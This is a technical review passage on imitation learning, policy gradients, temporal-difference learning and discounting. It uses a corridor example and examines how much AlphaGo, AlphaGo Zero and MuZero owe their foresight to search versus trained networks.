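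*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) tried a remedy that needed less computation. For each token during training, the program randomly gives the model either the true previous token or one that the model has generated. It nearly always gives the true token at first, then does so less often as training goes on. On image captioning, the method raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. It also helped the researchers win a captioning competition that year. On parsing, where the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence, the method raised accuracy on the standard F1 measure from 86.54 to 88.08.

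Part of the gain may come from training on any kind of disturbed input, not specifically from practice with the model's own mistakes, since supplying randomly chosen words also improved the captions slightly, to 29.2. Bengio and colleagues weren't sure whether the gain in parsing came from repairing the mismatch or from less overfitting. When they supplied only the model's own tokens from the start of training, the caption score fell to 11.2, since an untrained model produces little worth continuing.

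Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in the method. At each position, the model is trained to produce the word from the original text, whatever it has written so far. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has already produced "I took a walk", it is trained to write "walk" again. DAgger avoids this because its expert gives a new answer for each situation.

They instead scored the whole output. The model generates a complete sentence, a program compares it with a human reference using BLEU or a similar measure, and REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model to raise the expected score. How the model is adjusted for an early word therefore depends on how the whole sentence turns out. Training this way from random weights would be hopeless, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows between 10⁴⁰ and 10¹²⁰ possible sentences for lengths of 10 to 30 words.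 The researchers began with ordinary next-word training and gradually shifted to training on the model's own choices.

On summarisation, translation and captioning, this method beat next-word training and scheduled sampling when all the models generated one word at a time. It was also competitive with next-word models that used beam search, which extends several likely partial sentences in parallel, and it ran many times faster. The method was already reinforcement learning on text, although with a horizon of one sentence. Its reward measured overlap with a human-written sentence, so a good sentence could score poorly if it used different words.

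### When the horizon drops out

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for DAgger over plain behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that it can be far too pessimistic for a policy trained with the logarithmic loss, the loss that language models also use. Suppose the learner chooses from a set Π of |Π| possible policies, sees n demonstrations, and can earn a total reward between 0 and R. With J now standing for expected total reward, they prove that with probability at least 1−δ

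J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

H doesn't appear in this bound. If the task gives a single point for success, R is 1 and the bound is the same for 50 steps as for 5,000. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly. The older analysis has an additional factor of H in both cases.

If a candidate policy disagrees with the expert somewhere on 5% of complete runs, the chance that 200 demonstrations all fail to reveal a disagreement is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. That chance doesn't depend on the horizon, or the length of each demonstration. The logarithmic loss allows a similar argument for policies that choose actions probabilistically. Summed over a demonstration, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions, so it measures the fit to the whole run.

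This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who keep the error rate per step fixed as the horizon grows. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed, and because longer demonstrations contain more examples, the error rate per step can fall as the horizon grows.

However, the result requires the policies to share their weights across time steps, as a transformer does. With a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a quadratic lower bound even for learners that can query the expert. The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy, an assumption that Bagnell calls "generally far too strict".

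The bound above also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, which isn't true of people writing text. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H² when every step earns a reward. If the total reward has a fixed range, the bound still doesn't depend on H, but the loss shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many demonstrations.

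Their experiments used horizons of 50 to 500 steps in two standard environments: Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They scaled the rewards so that a longer run didn't earn more in total, and gave the imitator the same network design as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy. As the horizon grew, the gap in reward between expert and imitator stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider.

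In the text experiment, however, performance got worse as the sequences grew longer. The experiment used brackets instead of ordinary language, and a small transformer had to close three kinds of bracket in the right order. Foster and colleagues call performance on this task largely independent of H in their introduction, but their detailed results show the decline. They explain that longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy, and point out that the expert network's weights also grew with H. This is consistent with their theory, but it leaves the theory with little direct support from text. The good results on walking and shooting also come from tasks that stay equally hard at any length, whereas a long story or proof is usually harder than a short one.

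### Long texts before 2022

By 2020, language models could write several hundred words without obvious breakdown. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. People who tried to tell its news articles of about 500 words from human ones were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. If GPT-3 had made an average of one irreparable error per hundred words, fewer than 1% of those articles would have had none. Either its errors were much rarer than that, or most of them didn't ruin the text that followed.

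Brown and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself over the length of a document, began to lose coherence in sufficiently long passages, contradicted itself and inserted unrelated sentences. In the same discussion of limitations, they noted that the training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as only making predictions.

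These were impressions from reading samples, and they don't show how quickly coherence declined with length or why. It may have declined partly because the models could process only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-3's limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, so by the end of a longer text it no longer had access to the beginning.

### Writing the outline first

Other researchers tried to improve long texts by generating a plan first. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected about 300,000 stories from an online forum and the short prompts that inspired them. Their system first generated a premise like these prompts and then wrote a story from it. Human judges preferred its stories two to one over those of a strong model that wrote without a premise.

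Yao, Peng and colleagues used a more detailed outline in *Plan-and-Write* (2019). Given a title, their system chose a storyline of keywords, one for each sentence of a five-sentence story. It either completed the storyline before writing anything, or alternated between choosing a keyword and writing a sentence. Human raters found stories with a complete storyline more coherent and closer to the topic than stories written without a full plan. Because the stories were so short, this is better evidence that planning ahead helps than that it keeps long texts coherent.

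In both systems, the model that produced the outline had also learned by predicting one token after another. Supervised training could therefore produce a usable plan when the training data put the plan before the text. Thankaraj and colleagues later found something similar on path-star graphs. But neither system searched for a good plan by comparing the stories that different outlines would lead to.

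### Losing a plan and never having one

A model can produce a bad long text because it fails to carry out a plan or because it never had one. One way to tell which is to replace the model's own output with a correct history and see whether the failure disappears. The driving policy steers well in the middle of the road, so its failures begin in situations created by its own errors. A path-star model still guesses the first node even when given a correct history.

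The error formula can't distinguish the two. On the five-branch graphs, a path-star model that relies on the shortcut gets 80% of nodes right but only one path in five. If its errors were independent, 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of its paths would be correct. With longer branches, the formula's estimate at 80% accuracy would fall towards zero, while the model would still get one path in five right. DAgger or scheduled sampling would do little for such a model, because it can already continue from whatever node it has written and instead needs training that teaches it to choose the right one.

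The story experiments are harder to interpret because the human ratings fit two explanations. Readers preferred stories written from an outline. The models may have been better at following a plan than at forming one while writing. Or they may have formed a plan and then lost track of it, in which case an outline would help just as much by staying in the input as a reminder.

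## How does reinforcement learning make a present choice depend on distant results?

An agent at the start of a corridor might have two options: press a button, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or walk k steps to the far end for a reward of 10. Supervised learning can teach this choice only if someone supplies examples of the right answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to know the answer, because the agent tries both options and training changes its policy according to the return that followed each one.

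### The policy gradient

To begin with, treat the whole walk as a single decision. If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and G(a) is the return that follows, the expected return is

J = π(button) · G(button) + π(walk) · G(walk)

Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which gives the direction in which to change the network's weights so that J rises fastest. The returns come from the environment and don't depend on the weights, so

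∇J = G(button) · ∇π(button) + G(walk) · ∇π(walk)

The agent can't compute this from one run, because it sees the return of only one action. A rule of calculus helps: ∇π(a) equals π(a) · ∇log π(a). Substituting it gives

∇J = Σₐ π(a) · G(a) · ∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average of G(a) · ∇log π(a) over actions drawn from the policy. So the agent can estimate the gradient by acting, waiting for the return G(a), and multiplying it by ∇log π(a), the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely.

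For a run with many decisions, the probability of the whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the weights. This leaves

∇J = average over runs of Σₜ Gₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. (When J is a discounted return, an exact derivation puts an extra factor γᵗ in each term, which most programs leave out.) *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the general result remarkable, because nobody has to differentiate through the environment. A chess server or a physics simulator can stay a black box that returns only states and rewards. The formula multiplies each action by Gₜ, the return from that step onward, and leaves out the rewards that came earlier. As *Delays in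 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, future actions don't influence past rewards, so those terms average to zero and would only add noise.

This is the REINFORCE algorithm that Ranzato and colleagues applied to text. Ronald Williams published it in 1992, and *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the earliest policy gradient algorithm. It completes whole runs, calculates the return from every step, and adjusts the weights.

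REINFORCE does very little to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. If a Sokoban agent wanders in a circle and then finishes the level, the update makes the wandering more likely along with the good pushes. The updates favor good pushes over wandering only on average across many runs, because good pushes precede high returns more often.

### Better than expected

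In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and k = 10, walking has a return of 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.49, and pressing the button has a return of 1. Because both returns are positive, plain REINFORCE makes the button more likely every time the agent presses it. Walking gains in the long run only because its larger return produces larger updates.

Subtracting a baseline fixes this. A baseline is a number b(s) that may depend on the state but not on the action, and the update then uses Gₜ − b(sₜ) instead of Gₜ. The average gradient doesn't change, since the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Pushing every one of them up by the same factor has no effect overall, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves in two lines. The usual baseline is the value function V(s), the return to be expected from that state. The update to the weights θ becomes

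θ ← θ + α · (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where α is a small step size. An action becomes more likely if the return that followed was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower.

The corridor shows how much this can help. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of walking to 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), so a higher w makes walking more likely. Currently w is 0, so the agent makes each choice half the time, and its expected return is about 2.24.

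| What the agent did | Push on w without a baseline | Push on w with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Walked | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Pressed the button | −0.50 | +0.62 |
| Average | +0.62 | +0.62 |

Without the baseline, the agent has to average over many runs before it reliably moves in the right direction. Subtracting the baseline makes every run produce the same update, because pressing the button now counts as worse than expected. In real tasks, which have many more sources of randomness, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

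### Passing a late reward back one step at a time

The value function has to come from somewhere, and averaging the returns of many complete runs is the obvious way to estimate it. The other way uses a relation between neighbouring states that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked on such problems in the 1950s. A return consists of the next reward plus the discounted return from the following state, so the values must satisfy

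V(s) = average of [R + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward on leaving state s and s′ is the state that comes next. This Bellman equation makes a long-term quantity depend on a single step. If the value of s′ is right, the agent doesn't need to see anything beyond s′ to get the value of s right.

Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into an update. After each step, the agent compares its estimate for the state it has just left with the reward it received plus its estimate for the state it has reached, and moves the first towards the second:

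V(s) ← V(s) + α · [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In the corridor with k = 10 and γ = 0.9, the agent chooses to walk at step 0 and collects the reward at step 10, so there are eleven estimates along the route. All of them start at zero, and α is 1, so each update fully replaces the old estimate. The first walk changes only the last estimate, from 0 to 10, because every earlier step earned no reward and led to a step whose estimate was still zero. The second walk raises the estimate for step 9 to 9, and the third raises the estimate for step 8 to 8.1. The estimate for step 0 first changes on the eleventh walk, when it becomes 3.49 and exceeds the reward of 1 from the button.

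Practical step sizes are much smaller, so the result has less effect on earlier estimates as it is passed back. With α at 0.1, the last estimate reaches 1 after the first walk, the one before it reaches 0.09 after the second, and the one before that reaches about 0.008 after the third. Programs pass the result back faster by storing and replaying past runs, or by updating several steps at once.

Once the value estimates are accurate, an agent can learn from a mistake immediately. Suppose a Sokoban agent estimates a board's value at 4 points, pushes a box into a corner, and estimates the new board at −0.3 because only step costs lie ahead. With γ = 0.97, the reward plus the discounted new value is −0.01 − 0.29 = −0.30, about 4.3 points below the earlier estimate. Many algorithms use this difference in place of Gₜ − V(sₜ) in the policy gradient, which makes the push less likely without waiting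 for the level to end.

### Waiting for the full return

An agent that waits for the full return learns from the rewards it actually received. Its estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, but they vary a lot from run to run because the return includes the randomness of every later step. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that this variance can make REINFORCE slow to learn. Temporal-difference learning includes the randomness of only one step, but it relies on the estimate for the next state. If that estimate is wrong, the error, called bias, passes back to earlier states as readily as a true reward would.

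Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 20 steps after a choice brings an independent random reward with a standard deviation of 1, and ignore discounting. The full return then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. If one action is better than another by 0.5 on average, an agent learning from full returns needs about 640 trials of each for that difference to be twice its standard error. With one-step targets it needs about 32, provided its estimates of later rewards are already correct. They won't be at the start of training, and learning them also takes trials.

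Temporal-difference learning also combines evidence from different runs. Suppose an agent has won 75 of 100 games from a certain position, then reaches it by a new opening and loses. The opening's value is 0 under the full return and 0.75 under the one-step target (before discounting). The one-step target is the better guess if the position contains everything that affects the result. If the result also depends on something the agent can't see, such as a resource the new opening used up, the full return is safer. Many algorithms compromise by adding several actual rewards to an estimate of the rest.

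### How far ahead γ reaches

An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a return of 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). Researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Guez and colleagues used 0.97 in Sokoban, which gives a horizon of about 33 steps, and developers of agents for long games such as *Dota 2* set γ much closer to 1. Equivalently, the agent behaves as if each step had a probability of 1−γ of being the last.

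The effective horizon isn't a cut-off, since a reward at that distance still counts for a little over a third of its size. A large enough reward can therefore influence the choice from much further away. In the corridor, walking beats the button as long as 10γᵏ is greater than 1:

| γ | Effective horizon | Largest k at which the agent prefers the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 229 |
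| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 2,301 |

At γ = 0.9, the walk is worth about 1.09 when k is 21 and 0.98 when k is 22. The switch comes at about 2.3 effective horizons in each row, because the discount takes that long to cancel a tenfold difference. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon in a way that is closer to this result, as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. With ε at one tenth, this gives 22, 230 and 2,302 steps, each one more than the value in the last column.

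As γ rises, the best choice can change and then change back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The return from that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The best policy takes the right branch when γ is moderate and the left when it is very small or very large. A moderate γ gives the gain enough weight to affect the choice but largely discounts the loss that follows.

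No value of γ below 1 is enough for every task because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes, any effective horizon is too short for some task. In the corridor, increasing k is enough to create such a task. Developers can set γ to 1 in tasks that are sure to end. But a longer horizon exposes the estimates to chance over more steps, and errors in them last longer. *POMRL* (2022) deals with agents that plan with a model estimated from data. When there are few samples, these agents can get better results by planning with a smaller γ than the one used to measure success, and the best planning horizon grows as samples accumulate.

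Discounting by a constant factor also keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. An agent that prefers a reward of 10 at step 121 to a reward of 1 at step 100 will still prefer it when step 100 comes, because only the gap of 21 steps matters. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that other discounting schemes can lead to inconsistent policies if they restart from the present at each step. For example, an agent might set off down the corridor and then turn back for the button.

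### Copying a demonstrator in the same corridor

Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy recorded choices. If every demonstrator walked, the policy learns to walk, whether the reward was 20 steps away or 20,000. It likewise learns to press the button if every demonstrator did, even when the reward of 10 was only two steps away. The loss contains no rewards and no γ, so the policy's choices account for distant rewards only as far as the demonstrators' choices did. A cloned policy can therefore favour more distant rewards than a reinforcement learning agent with a modest γ would.

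The difference is clearer when the demonstrations are mixed. If 70% of the demonstrators walked, the loss is lowest when the policy walks 70% of the time. At k = 10 and γ = 0.9, that policy's expected return is about 2.74. The policy gradient would keep pushing it towards always walking, which has a return of 3.49.

The two updates are nearly the same formula. For a demonstrated action a*, behaviour cloning moves the weights along

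∇log π(a* | s)

and the policy gradient moves them along

(Gₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Benhamou (2019) makes this connection formally by recasting policy gradient methods as supervised learning in which discounted rewards replace the true labels. He notes that reinforcement learning still differs fundamentally because an agent's decision may influence the next state. REINFORCE trains on data from the policy's own actions, so the data change whenever the policy changes.

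The methods therefore differ in two respects, what training scores and whose actions produce the data, and these can vary separately:

| | Recorded actions of others | The network's own actions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a given answer | Behaviour cloning, next-token training | DAgger |
| Return | Imitation weighted by return | REINFORCE |

DAgger lets the learner act, but an expert still chooses between the button and the walk, and the learner copies that choice. Return-weighted imitation instead learns from recorded runs and gives more weight to those with higher returns, so it can pick the better of two things the demonstrators did. But if no demonstrator took the walk, the recordings contain no evidence of what is at the end of the corridor. The agent has to act for itself and have its results scored to find a distant reward that nobody has shown it.

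This comparison doesn't depend on the architecture, because Guez and colleagues trained their Sokoban network both ways, and Ranzato and colleagues did the same with their text model. The same network may make near-sighted choices after one kind of training and far-sighted choices after the other.

### Foresight without planning

After training, the corridor agent may simply map "start of the corridor" to "walk". All the comparing happened during training, over many runs, and the weights store only the result. This is foresight, but the policy needn't plan when it acts.

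Removing the reward at the end shows the difference. An agent that plans with a model can press the button on the next run after it learns of the change. The temporal-difference agent with k = 10 and α = 1 keeps walking, because the first run without the reward corrects only its last estimate, and the correction moves back through the earlier estimates as slowly as the information about the reward did. If it always picks the action with the higher estimate, it walks to the empty end eleven times before it presses the button. Chollet's complaint about the pedestrian who has to die thousands of times describes this kind of learning quite well.

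A policy trained by reinforcement learning may still plan. The update rewards results regardless of the computation that produced them, so a network may learn to look ahead internally if that raises the return.

### What the method needs

Reinforcement learning needs a reward signal, so someone has to be able to measure the result. It is easy to check whether a Sokoban level has been solved, but hard to measure how good a novel is. The reward also defines the task, so if the designers measure the wrong thing, an agent with a long horizon learns to pursue the wrong goal over many steps.

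Reinforcement learning also needs repeated trials, often a very large number. Games and simulators suit it because a program can restart them easily and failure does no harm. A robot can make far fewer attempts, and some decisions happen only once.

Finally, the agent needs a way to explore. Suppose it presses the button on its first run and then always chooses the action with the higher estimate. After that run, its estimates are 1 for the button and 0 for the walk, so it never walks and never learns that its estimate for walking is too low. Developers therefore make agents occasionally pick a random action, or keep the policy's probabilities away from 0 and 1. Policy gradients have a milder form of this problem. If the agent walks in only one run out of 1,000, the average push towards walking is about 250 times weaker than when it walks half the time.

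Random exploration also works less well as the reward gets further away. An agent that could give up at each of 21 steps and chose by tossing a coin would reach the end about once in two million attempts, which is why late and rare rewards are so hard to learn from. Starting from a cloned policy helps if the demonstrators reached the end at least sometimes, because the agent then receives the reward of 10 early in training and can learn from its return.

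## How far ahead did the game-playing systems act, and how much was due to search?

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround more territory than each other. A game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, and a stone placed early on can decide a fight much later. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, winning 5–0 against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. It used both trained networks and an explicit search, so the win alone doesn't show how much each contributed to its foresight. DeepMind also tested the policy network without search.

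### Two ways of training the same network

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, began with behaviour cloning. They trained a 13-layer network on about 30 million positions from strong players' games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of this network with REINFORCE, in games against earlier versions of itself. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every move before the end. They didn't discount the reward, so a move on turn 10 received full credit for a win 140 moves later.

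After one day of extra training, over about 1.3 million games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Both networks had the same structure and neither used search, so this is about as close as the research on games comes to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training.

The copy started with everything the original had learned from people, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to imitation, not what it achieves alone. The original was also one of the copy's first opponents, so the copy may have learned to exploit its weaknesses. But the improvement carried over to a very different opponent. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

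So a policy can act with a good deal of foresight without an explicit search. We can't tell from win rates whether this one compared continuations somewhere in its 13 layers. Its input also included a small amount of lookahead, because a separate routine worked out whether a ladder would succeed and gave the network the answer. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture some stones and the other keeps extending them, sometimes across the whole board.

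### How Monte Carlo tree search works

An exhaustive search of Go would have to consider roughly 250¹⁵⁰ sequences of moves. Monte Carlo tree search examines a tiny share of them and concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree of positions by running many simulations, and in AlphaGo each simulation had four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it prefers moves that have done well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried.
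2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position, and the policy network gives each legal move there a prior probability.
3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who will win from the new position.
4. **Backup.** It carries this estimate back along the path and updates the average result and the visit count of every move on it.

In the selection step, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

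Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that went through move a, N(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all moves in that position, P(a) is the move's prior probability, and c is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the program picks the moves that look best for the opponent.

For example, a search might have run 16 simulations from a position with three possible moves. Results range from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and c is 1.

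| Move | Prior P | Visits | Average result Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The next simulation follows B. Suppose it meets a strong reply and ends in a position worth only 0.05. B's average falls to 0.47 and its sum to 0.64, so the following simulation tries A instead. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This search is planning even by the strictest definition, and its model is the rules of the game.

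AlphaGo evaluated each new position in two ways and averaged the results. A fast, simple policy played the game out to the end, and a value network estimated the result directly. The researchers had trained the value network to predict who would win when the reinforcement learning policy played itself, using 30 million positions, each from a different game. One pass through this network was almost as accurate as having that policy play many games to the end, and it took 15,000 times less computation. The search could therefore take the end of the game into account without reaching it, so a program that searches only a few moves ahead may still choose moves based on their consequences a hundred moves later.

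The policy trained on human moves guided the search better than the stronger reinforcement learning policy. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. Variety helps because search works by comparing alternatives. The value network, however, worked better when it was based on the reinforcement learning policy.

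### Training a network on its own search

AlphaGo's successor used search during training as well. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced two years after the match with Fan Hui, learned without human games and started from completely random play. Its single network produces both a probability p(a) for each move and a value v for the position. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues' *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program plays against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before every move. Training then adjusts the network to lower the loss

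l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the value with the actual result z, which is 1 or −1. In the second, π(a) is the search's probability for move a, based on how often the search visited it. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 30% to a move, but the search spends 1,120 of its 1,600 simulations on it. Training then moves the network's probability towards 70%. In the next games, the improved network guides the search to better moves, which become the targets for the next round of training.

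The second term is the loss used in behaviour cloning, with the search in place of a human expert. As in DAgger, the expert labels situations that arise from the learner's own play, but this expert improves as the learner does. So one of the most celebrated successes of reinforcement learning trained its policy by imitation. The network could learn far-sighted moves this way because the search produced the targets by planning ahead, and the values that guided the search came from the results of whole games.

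After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many, so Chollet's complaint about the amount of experience such systems need still applied. The researchers also trained the same architecture to predict human moves. That network remained better at predicting them, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

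For both programs, the researchers compared play with and without search. They used Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Without search | With search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, on a single machine | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |

AlphaGo's figure without search is for the policy trained on human moves. The reinforcement learning policy won 80% of its games against that policy, a gain of about 240 points, which would still put it more than 1,100 points below the full program. AlphaGo also played better with more computing power. A version spread over many machines, with 176 graphics processors instead of 8, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. Guez and colleagues later proposed improvement with extra thinking time as a mark of planning,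 and AlphaGo clearly showed that improvement.

Without search, AlphaGo Zero was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten Fan Hui, which rated 3,144 with its search running on those 176 processors. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned to find in one pass much of what the older program needed a search to find, although it was also larger and better designed. The network had been trained on the results of search, but it still needed search to play Go at the highest level. Search added 2,130 points to its rating. The rating formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. That figure is too extreme to be reliable, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

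AlphaGo Zero's foresight also developed during training. After three hours, it greedily captured stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it took account of influence and territory, which pay off much later. But it understood ladders, which are chases made up of forced moves, only late in training, although people learn them early on. This could be because a person can follow a ladder one move at a time, while a network that judges a position by its appearance may struggle to tell how the chase will end. The researchers only call the delay surprising.

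AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and reached superhuman strength in both, as well as in Go. The only specialist knowledge it received was the rules, but these are very useful to a planner because they determine exactly what position follows each move, however long the sequence.

### MuZero plans with a learned model

MuZero has to learn such a model. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) describes the model's three parts. An encoder turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function gives a policy and a value for any hidden state. The tree search works much as in AlphaGo Zero, except that its positions are predicted hidden states.

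To train the model, a program encodes the observation at the start of a stretch of recorded play, then feeds in the actions the agent took. At each step, it compares three predictions with targets. The predicted reward should match the actual reward, the predicted policy should match the probabilities from the search, and the predicted value should match the next n actual rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board. In Sokoban, it needs to record that a box is stuck in a corner because this changes the later rewards, but it can leave out the colour of the walls.

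This method matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set records on Atari video games. But because so many of its parts were learned, its success doesn't show how much the search contributed.

### What MuZero gained from search

Hamrick and colleagues tested this by removing search from one part of the system at a time. They used eight tasks: the Atari games *Ms. Pacman* and *Hero*, a small version of Pacman with changing mazes, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three tasks that control a simulated body. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of full MuZero.

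| Search sets the training targets | Search picks moves during training | Search picks moves during the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

When the targets didn't come from the search, the agent still used its model to compute them by looking one step ahead, so even the first row isn't entirely model-free.

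Search helped mostly during training. It gave the policy better moves to imitate, and playing those moves took the agent into situations that a weaker policy would seldom reach. After training, an agent that used only its policy kept about 90% of the full score. Search during the test mattered a lot only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum.

In the other tasks, MuZero planned during training and could mostly act without planning afterwards. It scored highly without search partly because the tasks were easy for a trained agent. Full MuZero solved 97% of its Sokoban levels, so there was little left to improve. The researchers conclude that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, may not demand sophisticated reasoning. Their result for Go fits the large gap between AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search.

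Deep search was also often unnecessary. When the researchers limited the tree to two steps but kept the number of simulations the same, performance hardly changed in most tasks and stayed reasonable even in Sokoban and Go. The agents still accounted for rewards beyond those two steps, because each branch ended in a value estimate that covered them. The search only had to compare the first few moves.

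Value estimates can also mislead a search. The researchers tested an agent that tried each of the five possible actions in this version of Sokoban in a perfect simulator and chose the one with the highest estimated value. It did much worse than the trained policy did without search. The value function had learned from the agent's own play, so its estimates were less reliable for actions that the policy rarely took. For example, a competent agent seldom pushes a box into a corner, so its estimates may be wrong for the resulting boards, which the search needs to reject. Monte Carlo tree search largely avoids this problem because its prior probabilities steer it away from unlikely actions.

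More search per move helped little. Using 625 simulations per move, rather than the 10 to 50 used in training for these tasks, lowered the median score by 4.7 points (the researchers didn't run this test on Go). They suspect that errors in the learned model accumulated over longer imagined sequences. Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator removed that source of error, but the median gain was only about two points.

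Search didn't help much in new situations either. The researchers trained Pacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents still did far worse than ones trained on the new kind of maze. Many people, Chollet among them, expected abstract models to help most with unfamiliar situations. This experiment suggests that, besides a correct model, a planner needs a policy and values that fit the new situation, because they guide which possibilities it examines and how it rates them.

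### Where the learned model fails

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model more directly. They trained 20 to 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft in a simple simulator, and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. They compared the rewards the model predicted for various sequences of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

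The model was very accurate a step or two ahead, but its errors grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps it was trained to predict. It was also less accurate for actions that the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what a planner can discover, because the search won't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

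To test the learned model on its own, He and colleagues removed the prior probabilities and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. This unguided search could find good actions when it used the true environment as its model. With the learned model, it worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The test was hard, since the random play ran for up to 128 steps in a model trained on 10. But it shows that MuZero hadn't learned the rules of its environment in a form that a planner could use without the priors and value estimates.

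Restoring the prior probabilities helped. The usual explanation is that a good prior saves time, and the researchers add that it also favours familiar actions, for which the model is most accurate. So MuZero's search works best on actions close to those the agent already takes. They speculate that the model may contribute mainly by helping the network represent policies and values better, and less by letting it explore new plans.

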